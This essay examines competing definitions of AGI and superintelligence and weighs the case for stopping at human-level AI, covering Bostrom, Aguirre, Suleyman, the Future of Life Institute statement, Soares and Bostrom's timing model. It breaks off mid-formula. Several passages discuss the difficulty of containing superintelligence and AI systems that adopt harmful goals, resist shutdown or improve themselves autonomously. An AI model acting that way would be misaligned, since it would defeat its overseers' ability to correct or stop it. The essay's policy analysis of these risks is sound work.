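# AGI and superintelligence: the argument that human-level AI is enough

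## What AGI and superintelligence mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable people across most mental work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best people in almost every field of thought. The physicist Anthony Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI all set out to build AGI. Executives across the industry now speak of superintelligence as the next stage.

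Some people think that AGI alone would achieve most of what people want from AI (the sufficiency claim), and that superintelligence would add too little, or be too hard to control, to be worth building. Others think the biggest gains lie beyond AGI, and a few deny that AGI and superintelligence are two separate things. Much of this disagreement depends on where AGI ends and superintelligence begins, which researchers have defined in several incompatible ways.

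### Superintelligence, from Good to Bostrom

Superintelligence is an older idea than AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

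Most writers now start from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost all fields, with social skills and wisdom counted alongside scientific work. The definition does not specify what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. Bostrom also ruled out companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and in many fields they do worse than a single brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

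Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, kept the comparison with individual people and added a higher level, "strong superintelligence", for a system vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. The gap between outperforming the best person and outperforming the whole species is enormous, but people often use "superintelligence" for both.

The book also separates three ways of being superintelligent, which *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, summarises:

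- A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster. The outside world would seem very slow to it.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that split into parallel parts, and it improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, however long they take, much as other animals cannot do what people do.

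These perform differently on ordinary tasks. In the guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner. Bostrom expected the differences to disappear in the long run, because any one of the three could eventually build the others. Speed and numbers matter to the sufficiency claim because neither requires a thought that a human could not have had. A developer who already has AGI and enough computers can supply both, which is why some writers hold that many copies of an AGI already amount to a superintelligence.

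### Four definitions of AGI

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper on military technology. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and adds that people now often use the term as shorthand for highly capable AI of various kinds. Four attempts to define it more precisely have shaped the debate.

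Under OpenAI's charter, an AGI is a highly autonomous system that does most "economically valuable work" better than humans. This definition is appealing because people can measure a system's performance using wages and prices, without examining how it works internally. But relying on economic value also has drawbacks. Some aspects of intelligence, such as emotional insight, have no clear price. A system's work also has economic value only if people allow the system to do it, so a system that could replace accountants might never qualify as AGI in a country that forbids it from doing so.

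**Google DeepMind's levels.** That criticism comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known by the rest of its title, "Levels of AGI". They replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is generality, either narrow (a clearly scoped task or set of tasks) or general (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills). The other is performance, which they measure against adults who have the skill in question:

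| Level | Performance |
| --- | --- |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone |

A general system is assigned a level if it reaches that level on most tasks, though Morris and colleagues declined to specify what share counts as "most". AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was superhuman but narrow, while the ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only "Emerging". Superintelligence is the highest level for a general system, one step above "Exceptional AGI". The grid is much coarser on breadth than on performance, since it classes systems only as "narrow" or "general". *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this two-way choice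 and proposed five degrees of generality instead.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It tests for this in ten domains drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a long-established psychological model of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower skills. Reasoning, for instance, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for working out what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adapting to unstated rules. A system must score all 100 points to count as AGI.

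GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, scored 27. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, 7 in reasoning, and zero in storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would in effect have amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) goes further, arguing that an arithmetic mean lets excellence in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. The choice of average matters a lot for GPT-5, because the geometric mean of its ten scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero.

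Aguirre defines AGI as the overlap of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. AI that lacks at least one of these is what Aguirre calls tool AI, which remains an instrument of its users. Examples are a chess program, which is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chatbot that has broad abilities but still needs someone to direct it. "Full" AGI must match or exceed top human experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, a threshold that Aguirre acknowledges no single person meets. Superintelligence lies beyond full AGI. As a bare minimum, Aguirre suggests picturing a great many AGIs, each much more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating superbly.

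### One system, four verdicts

Suppose everyone agrees on the facts about a hypothetical AI system. It does every kind of desk work (coding, bookkeeping, legal drafting, market research) better than 92% of the people trained for each job. It can complete a day-long task alone. It would earn full marks in nine of the ten Hendrycks domains. But it retains nothing after a session ends, including anything a colleague taught it.

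| Definition | Verdict | What decides it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably AGI | whether physical work counts, and which humans it must outperform |
| Levels of AGI | Expert AGI, a level above "Competent" | most tasks are past the 90th percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI, 90 out of 100 | the zero for long-term memory storage |
| Aguirre | "Partial" AGI only | expert level, but short of the top experts |

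Even the first two rows are less certain than they look. Morris and colleagues thought OpenAI's threshold was closest to their "Exceptional" level, the 99th percentile, and on that reading the system doesn't meet the charter's definition. It could also lose its place on their grid if testers decided that a skill forgotten overnight was never learned.

Small changes to the system would change which definitions it meets. If it could remember past sessions, it would score 100 on the Hendrycks scale, while Aguirre's answer would stay the same. If it then lost its autonomy and acted only when someone prompted it at each step, it would fail the charter's definition, but its Hendrycks score might not change. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the psychometric definition behind that score excludes autonomous agency and leaves open whether prompted performance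 is enough.

The upper boundary of AGI is no clearer. If an AI were slightly better than the best living person at every mental task, Morris and colleagues would class it as a superintelligence because it outperforms everyone, while Aguirre would call it full AGI. Bostrom would not call it a superintelligence, because it is not *much* smarter than the best human brains. One of the AGI definitions collected in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) requires AI to beat the smartest humans at all cognitive skills, which is close to what Bostrom meant by superintelligence.

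### Why "human-level" settles so little

Most of these disagreements trace back to the phrase "human-level", which leaves at least four things unsaid.

Definitions of human-level AI differ on which humans to compare the AI with. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, would use a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The earlier DeepMind grid uses people who already have the relevant skill. Hendrycks and colleagues use a highly proficient, educated adult, and Aguirre uses the top experts. The choice matters a great deal in practice because the median adult cannot draft a commercial contract. An AI that matches the median adult at contract law is therefore useless to a law firm, while one that matches the median lawyer could take a lawyer's job.

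All the definitions except the charter's explicitly exclude physical work. Within mental work, AI's abilities are what researchers call "jagged", far above human performance in some areas and far below it in others. An AI that is human-level on average may not be human-level in any single area. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that this makes progress hard to judge, because a system that beats people in 80 percent of domains might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20 percent. A definition that requires expert performance at *all* tasks still works when abilities are uneven, but it is little help in describing a system that nearly meets it.

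Hendrycks and colleagues give speed 10 points in 100, mostly for things like reaction time and reading rate. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, and recommend measuring it separately. Neither approach puts much weight on very high speed, which can greatly increase how much work a system does. Someone in a full-time job works about 2,000 hours a year, and a system with exactly that person's skill, running at 100 times the speed, would do the same work in 20 hours.

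Training a second surgeon takes about as long as training the first, but a developer who has trained one AGI can run as many copies as the available chips allow. Each copy has everything the original learned, and none of them gets tired. All four definitions of AGI cover what a system can do but not how many copies of it are running. The same definition therefore applies to a single human-level AI, which would be like one more colleague, and to a million of them, which would amount to a new workforce.

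### Where the models of late 2026 stand

Recent mathematical proofs by AI show why it is hard to judge a system's level. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, proving that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026). In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recorded in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This work is superhuman by the standard of what mathematicians had managed before, but the Navier–Stokes result is evidence about a very large team as much as about any one system.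 If all 10,000 agents ran throughout, they put in 880,000 hours, or some 440 years of full-time human work.

The same generation of models is much less impressive at other work. OpenAI (2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Part of the weakness may be that models don't notice when they are failing. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept using the same bad strategy after repeated failures on a chess endgame problem, although it had already loaded a chess library that could have checked whether its positions were valid. That was in the spring, and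 newer models may well do better on that problem, but OpenAI's October figures suggest that performance is still uneven.

In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already qualify as AGI. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, they weigh evidence in tiers, as one might with a person. The first tier is adequate conversation, the second is expert performance, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving, and the third is revolutionary discoveries of a kind few humans ever make. Models had met the first two by the time the four scholars wrote. They argue that nobody demands the third of a human before calling that person intelligent, and that people who insist on it for AI are confusing AGI with superintelligence.

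Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that this mistakes test results for intelligence. They take general intelligence to mean coping reliably with new situations, and they find current models brittle, without lasting goals, and dependent on people to set up and check their work. They also played down AI's mathematical results, arguing that it had solved open problems up to then by quickly recombining known techniques, and that some of those problems had stayed open mainly because they were obscure.

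That last point is weaker now than when it was made, because Navier–Stokes is not an obscure problem. The rest of the reply is stronger, since success with proofs that a computer can check is poor evidence of how a system behaves when nobody can easily tell whether it has gone wrong. Chen and colleagues reasonably argue that no human would pass some of the tests that critics set for AGI. The two sides could agree on all of a system's scores and failures and still disagree on whether to call it AGI.

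On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the federal government, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Existing laws are unchanged, according to Free Press Journal's *'Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence'* (2026), and the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). Giella found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) that some agencies were still using "AI" in December. Because the official term covers even spam filters, anyone who wants to regulate superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, as the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, has to define what they mean by it.

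### Working definitions

From here on, "AGI" and "human-level AI" both mean AI that matches capable people across most mental work, roughly the "Competent" to "Expert" range of the DeepMind grid. The models of late 2026 are close enough to this level that people who accept the definition can reasonably disagree about whether they qualify. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best people in almost every field of thought. AlphaFold does not count, and neither would a system that was far better than every living mathematician but ordinary at everything else.

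An AI as good as the top expert in every field would fall in the wide gap between these definitions. Aguirre's "full AGI" starts at that level, so Aguirre's argument against building AGI is about something much stronger than AGI as defined here. Readers who miss this will think Aguirre and the defenders of human-level AI disagree more than they do. Neither definition specifies how fast the AI runs or how many copies there are. The claim that AGI would be enough to cure most diseases, for example, may be plausible for ten million fast copies but very implausible for a hundred slow ones.

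## The case for stopping at AGI

Few people who would stop at AGI set out their whole argument. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. AGI would achieve most of what people want from AI.
2. Superintelligence would add little to that, or its extra benefit is too uncertain to count on.
3. Superintelligence would be far harder to control than AGI, and its consequences would be harder to manage.
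4. People can have AGI without going on to superintelligence.

The conclusion is that developers should build AGI but not superintelligence. Premise 1 is the sufficiency claim. Premises 1 to 3 together imply that superintelligence is not worth building, and premise 4 implies that people can choose not to build it.

A simple model shows how much the premises depend on one another. Suppose AGI alone would achieve a fraction *f* of the good that AGI and a well-controlled superintelligence would achieve together. Suppose also that building superintelligence carries a probability *p* of losing control, and that losing control would destroy everything, including what AGI had already achieved. If the total good is counted as 1, stopping at AGI is worth *f* and going on has an expected value of 1 − *p*, so going on is better only if *p* is less than 1 − *f*. If AGI would achieve 80 percent of the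 total, the two options are equal when the chance of losing control is 20 percent. If AGI would achieve only 5 percent, someone who cares only about expected value should accept any risk below 95 percent.

So a defender of stopping doesn't need extreme versions of both premise 1 and premise 3, because a strong case for one makes up for a weak case for the other. But this crude model ignores the risks of AGI itself and any outcome worse than losing everything, and it assumes we build superintelligence either now or never. If ten more years of safety research would halve *p*, waiting might be better than either.

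The evidence for premise 1 is estimates of what human-level AI could do for medicine, science and the economy, and of how much bottlenecks would limit it. A bottleneck is a step, such as a clinical trial, that more intelligence may not shorten. Premise 2 depends on what AGI would leave undone and whether greater intelligence would help with it. If clinical trials set the pace of medicine, superintelligence would add little, but AGI would also achieve less.

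Premise 3 needs evidence that control gets harder as the capability gap between an AI and its supervisors grows. If AI is hard to control mainly because it acts autonomously, AGI could be just as hard to control as superintelligence. The premise's claim about consequences needs separate support, since a superintelligence that obeys its owners could still do a lot of harm to everyone else. Premise 4 needs evidence on whether AGI would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence soon followed, and whether governments and companies could hold back from building it if they wanted to.

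Defenders also have to use the same definition of AGI throughout, because switching between definitions makes the argument look stronger than it is. Premise 1 is most plausible if AGI means millions of copies running at high speed, while premises 3 and 4 are most plausible if it means a modest number of slower copies.

### "What Good is Superintelligent AI?"

The fullest philosophical statement of the case is *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025), a book chapter by Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. De Villiers-Botha wrote it in response to claims that superintelligence will fix the climate and bring "massive prosperity", as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put it in 2024. Some enthusiasts want to build AI faster even if its energy use worsens climate change, because they expect the resulting superintelligence to repair the damage.

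De Villiers-Botha concludes that there are presumptive reasons to build AGI, meaning reasons that hold unless something outweighs them, and even to accept some of its risks. An AI that matched people at most tasks could take over dangerous work and drudgery. It could also replace human workers cheaply, which counts as a benefit on some views of what is valuable. The rest of the chapter is about whether this reasoning also applies to superintelligence.

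People know what human-level workers are useful for because they have always had them. They have no such experience with superintelligence, so its advocates have to explain what it would do and how. De Villiers-Botha finds very little explanation of this kind and gives several reasons to doubt that a good one exists.

Intelligence consists of many abilities, rather than a single quantity that a superintelligence has more of. Bats, caterpillars and chimpanzees have very different mental abilities, and each animal's abilities serve it well enough in its own surroundings. An extra ability can even be a burden if it uses energy or brings in more information than the animal can sort through. Calling an AI "superintelligent" therefore means little without specifying what it is superintelligent at.

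De Villiers-Botha argues that using superintelligence to solve human problems poses a dilemma. An AI that reached the upper limit on every dimension of intelligence might solve any problem that has a solution. But nobody knows how to build one, and it might need so much computing power and time that its answer to climate change would come too late. A more limited AI, better than people only at the abilities that matter for human problems, is more achievable. But its designers would have to restrict it without knowing which abilities the solutions require, so they might leave out a crucial one.

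The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because superintelligence in Bostrom's sense requires far less than reaching the upper limit on every possible dimension, and developers who train a system on a very broad range of material don't have to pick its abilities one by one. The complaint about the burden of proof is still fair, since "better than people at science and social skills" sounds useful for ending poverty but doesn't describe how poverty would end.

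**Coordination.** Problems such as poverty and climate change persist partly because many people, firms and governments act in their own short-term interest, and someone would have to persuade them to change. A solution would also have to be morally acceptable to everyone, affordable, and possible to carry out in time. De Villiers-Botha points out that no such solution may exist, in which case even a superintelligence could not find one.

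This argument supports premise 2 more strongly than anything else in the chapter, but it also counts against premise 1. If poverty is mainly a coordination problem, AGI won't end it either, and "most of what people want from AI" has to mean something more modest. But technology can also make coordination unnecessary. Where clean power is cheaper than coal, a power company has its own reasons to switch. De Villiers-Botha allows that a superintelligence might find a cheap and easy fix for climate change, but thinks there is a significant chance that it would not. The question for premise 2 is whether AGI could find the same fix.

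An AI might instead address coordination problems directly by being extraordinarily persuasive, which would be a real benefit that AGI lacked. But an AI that could persuade every government to sign a climate treaty could also persuade them to do other things, so this reply weakens premise 2 only by strengthening premise 3.

De Villiers-Botha borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's claim that nobody can create human-like intelligence without giving it a high degree of autonomy. To solve problems that people cannot, a superintelligence would have to set goals freely, gather information and assess strategies nobody had thought of. That freedom would also let it adopt goals that are bad for people, much as people can override the goals evolution gave them. Even an AI that started out aligned might not stay aligned. Societies use rewards and punishments to keep their members in line, and de Villiers-Botha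 thinks a superintelligence may need something similar.

Dennett's claim is about *human-like* intelligence, so it applies to AGI before it applies to superintelligence, which makes it an awkward argument for stopping at AGI. It supports premise 3 only if autonomy keeps rising beyond the human level and becomes more dangerous as it does. The argument also moves quickly from freedom over means to freedom over ends. An AI that works on a hard problem must choose many intermediate goals for itself, but it can do that while people choose the problem. Only evidence about real systems can settle how often the first kind of freedom leads to the second.

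The chapter's remarks on what AI cannot do have aged badly. De Villiers-Botha saw no good reason to assume that fluency in language could turn into scientific creativity, and treated it as an open question whether current methods could produce even AGI. The AI-written proofs of 2026 count against the first view, and if Chen and colleagues are right that language models already qualify as AGI, the second question is settled. Today's systems are not superintelligent in Bostrom's sense, but it is now much harder to defend the chapter's claim that there is no reason to be confident that superintelligence is even possible, "let alone imminent or inevitable".

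This removes one of the chapter's main arguments. De Villiers-Botha argues that it would be reckless to worsen climate change for a payoff that "will almost certainly not be realised in time", but that argument fails if superintelligence could arrive within a few years. The arguments about coordination and autonomy still hold, because neither depends on how capable AI was in 2025. So does the point about dimensions, since the models of late 2026 are still far better at some kinds of work than at others. The remaining case is that superintelligence might not help much and might not stay under control, but it no longer includes the reassurance that superintelligence is a long way off.

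### Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence"

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, expects AI to exceed human-level performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028 (Lichtenberg, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*, 2026). But he calls unbounded superintelligence an "anti-goal", something developers should deliberately avoid.

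In his November 2025 essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman defines AGI as the point at which AI matches human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence as AI that goes far beyond it. A superintelligence would have an open-ended ability to learn how to learn, so it would probably keep improving. People would therefore have to keep containing it (keeping it secure and controlled) and aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them) forever. Every laboratory, start-up, government and person building AI in a garage would have to succeed at this. Suleyman says he has never met a developer, safety researcher or policy expert who had a reassuring answer about how to guarantee that.

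That is an argument for premise 3, and it depends more on continuous self-improvement than on the level of intelligence. A system far more capable than people that never changed would still need containing, but its overseers would not face a more capable one each time they finished their work. An AGI that kept improving itself would pose Suleyman's problem from the start.

Suleyman's alternative is "humanist superintelligence", which he describes as systems that each address particular problems, tend to be specific to one domain, and have real limits on their autonomy. He takes medicine as the model for this approach. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved 85 percent of a set of very difficult published cases, while Suleyman says doctors solve about 20 percent at best. He also wants AI that helps bring about cheap clean energy, and an AI companion for everyone who would like one.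 He hopes this approach will unlock "almost all the benefits of AI, while avoiding the most extreme risks".

That last claim closely resembles the sufficiency claim, but it is about a different kind of AI. Like AlphaFold, a system that only diagnoses illness is not a superintelligence, however good it gets. It is closer to the tool AI that Aguirre favours. So the case for humanist superintelligence, despite the name, is mostly an argument for doing without superintelligence.

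Suleyman's own examples may not fit the description well. A companion that helps people learn, act and be productive has to be competent at nearly everything its users do. Developing fusion power and redesigning batteries, electricity grids and supply chains also spans several domains. According to Lichtenberg, by December 2026 Suleyman was predicting "incredible planners, decision makers with great judgment and taste", which sounds like general AI. If the most valuable uses need breadth, safety has to come mostly from limits on autonomy, and limits on domain contribute less than the essay suggests.

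Suleyman also acknowledges in the essay that less safe versions of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely than safer ones, which creates a collective action problem. He says companies and governments will have to solve this by coordinating, but does not describe how. Microsoft's own restraint is modest so far. Suleyman told Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* that the company deliberately stays two or three months behind the frontier because being at the front costs so much. That would delay any danger by about three months at most. The lag may also not be entirely by choice, since Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported. Those limits were ending when Suleyman announced the superintelligence team in November 2025.

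In September 2026 Microsoft turned the idea into a draft code of conduct for its models, built on the principle that "people matter more than AI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* (2026). The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It binds only Microsoft, so competitors can still build less restricted models.

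### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and only if the public strongly supports it.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported an early count of over 50,000 signatories and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The total has since reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and political figures as far apart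 as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

They can all sign the Statement because it commits them to so little. It doesn't address how much AGI would achieve or whether superintelligence would be worth having. Someone who thinks superintelligence would be the best thing ever to happen, but only if it is safe, can sign in good conscience. In the model above, this person thinks *f* is small and *p* is currently too high, and wants to wait until *p* falls.

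The signatories' comments differ widely. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Bengio on what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which treats it as a possible destination. Russell says that the proposal is not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore both call superintelligence "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry says it isn't needed to get the most out of AI. These three accept premise 2 but give no evidence for it in these short comments. None of them mentions AGI, and Harari and Moore want controllable AI tools instead.

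Whether the Statement's prohibition would cover AGI also depends on where superintelligence begins. Its preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. Hardin's press release uses a lower threshold, AI that outperforms all humans at *most* cognitive tasks. An AI slightly better than every living person at three-quarters of mental work would be banned under the press release's definition but not the preamble's. A prohibition with the lower threshold would cover some systems that many people would call AGI.

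In a poll of Americans that the institute published alongside the Statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the poll showed that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. That claim goes beyond the figures, because people who reject unregulated development or have no opinion do not necessarily oppose a race. The 64 percent figure is the better one to use, and it measures support for a conditional delay, which is also all that the Statement asks for.

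*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) comes closer to opposing AGI. The institute endorsed it in March together with trade unions, religious groups and others, and Ekō also circulates the text for signature as *Say No To Reckless AI*. The declaration repeats the Statement's two conditions, rejects designs that can improve themselves autonomously or resist shutdown, and condemns a "race to replace" people in most jobs. AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it would make that replacement possible.

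### Who accepts AGI, and who does not

People who oppose superintelligence often appear on the same platforms, but they hold quite different views of AGI.

| Who | View of AGI | View of superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| De Villiers-Botha | Accepts it, with some of its risks | Not worth substantial risks |
| Suleyman | Accepts human-level AI with limits on its autonomy | Rejects the unbounded kind |
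| The Statement | Silent | Prohibit it until the two conditions hold |
| Bengio and Russell, in their comments on the Statement | Do not call for stopping there or short of it | Acceptable if safe |
| Harari and Moore, in theirs | Silent, but want controllable tools | Unnecessary and dangerous |
| Aguirre | Rejects full AGI and prefers tool AI | Rejects it |

Aguirre's place in the table is easy to miss because Aguirre is the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, whose public demand is narrower than Aguirre's own position. The Statement's text would permit the AGI that Aguirre opposes.

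Of the writers discussed here, de Villiers-Botha comes closest to holding all four premises, but the chapter concludes only that superintelligence doesn't justify taking large risks now. The better-known campaigners mostly favour tools over both AGI and superintelligence. Their position requires a stronger version of premise 1, that tool AI alone would achieve most of what people want. But it avoids an objection to stopping at AGI, which is that an AGI as autonomous as a person may already be hard to control.

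## The case for going on to superintelligence

People who want to go on to superintelligence mostly reject premises 1 and 2. They think AGI couldn't deliver the biggest gains, above all an end to ageing and lasting protection from other dangerous technologies. They also think these gains justify a considerable risk, but they disagree sharply about when to take that risk. Nate Soares thinks humanity needs superintelligence in the long run, but wants governments to ban research towards it for now. Nick Bostrom thinks that if the wait is long, most people alive today could lose their chance of a much longer life.

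### What the companies want it for

*Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, who wanted to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". The essay adds that such hopes have shrunk as AI has come closer, partly because people who work on policy don't want to sound like science fiction.

In January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025) and was starting to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for a "country of geniuses in a data center" that would fit a century of scientific progress into a decade.

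OpenAI has since qualified its aim. In a 2026 note, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reaffirmed their commitment to AGI but wrote that they do not want to automate everything entirely, according to TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'*. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". They would like the leading laboratories to agree on those limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

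Little of this explains what superintelligence would add to AGI. Altman and Brockman list faster scientific discovery, new businesses, treatments for diseases and stronger national security as benefits, and write that AI is already helping with all of them. Amodei's compressed century would come from many AIs at the level of human geniuses, which is closer to Aguirre's full AGI than to superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. A defender of the sufficiency claim could cite both accounts in support of premise 1. In proposing limits, OpenAI also concedes that beyond some level, the drawbacks of extra capability outweigh its benefits. Defenders of stopping at AGI agree, but would set that level lower.

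### Soares on the long run

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In a 2022 essay he argued that superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future but far from sufficient for one. He expects that a superintelligence built without a large effort at alignment would pursue something worthless and leave a wasteland. He gives three reasons for calling superintelligence necessary, all of which concern the whole future of the species.

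He sees intelligence as a way to solve any kind of problem. More of it can mean finding a solution quickly rather than never. A person can hold fewer than ten items in working memory, while an artificial mind might attend to millions of connected thoughts at once.

Soares thinks one of the problems, deciding what the future should look like, is subtle enough that people would solve it much better with superintelligent help. He doesn't think the AI would have to decide everything. It might set up some guardrails and hand most of the choices back to people.

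Soares's last reason is the threat of aliens. If humanity could never build superintelligence, he would put the odds, off the cuff, at four to one that an alien species, or an AI that aliens had built, would eventually overpower humanity. He expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away, so this has no bearing on what anyone should build this century.

Soares then sets the aliens aside and asks how humanity would do alone without superintelligence. He is fairly hopeful, provided people avoid destroying themselves or getting stuck under a permanent totalitarian regime. People of present-day intelligence could do much of what a superintelligence would do, "but the long way", with enormous numbers of people, excellent cooperation and a lot of patience. He still expects the result to be orders of magnitude worse than a future with aligned superintelligence.

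That comparison is with people, though, and many fast copies of an AGI could supply much of what Soares says people would need. Soares accepts that the outcome depends a lot on how much AI assistance people have. AGI could not supply thoughts that are beyond human-level minds, however many there are and however fast they run. If most of the value of the future depends on such thoughts, Soares is right that giving them up forever would be a terrible loss. But he offers no way to estimate how much of that value depends on them.

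His argument also gives no reason to hurry. If the future lasts a billion years, waiting a century for better safety research uses up one ten-millionth of it. In 2022 Soares opposed giving up superintelligence permanently but favoured delaying it until people had solved alignment. He now argues for an international ban on research towards it, in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*. So someone could accept everything in the 2022 essay and still want developers to stop at AGI for several generations.

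### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) supplies the missing reason to hurry by taking a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by how it affects people who exist now. On this view the present is already a disaster, because about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence.

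He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. He compares it instead to surgery that might kill the patient, but without which the patient will die of heart disease.

Bostrom expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, for example by regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's destroys. He also thinks it could counter new bioweapons and help governments avoid war.

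His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, roughly 0.07 percent a year, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. Suppose the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It raises life expectancy if

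(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent.

The general version has an annual risk of death *m*₀ before the launch and *m*₁ after it, and weights *q*₀ and *q*₁ for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching is then better if

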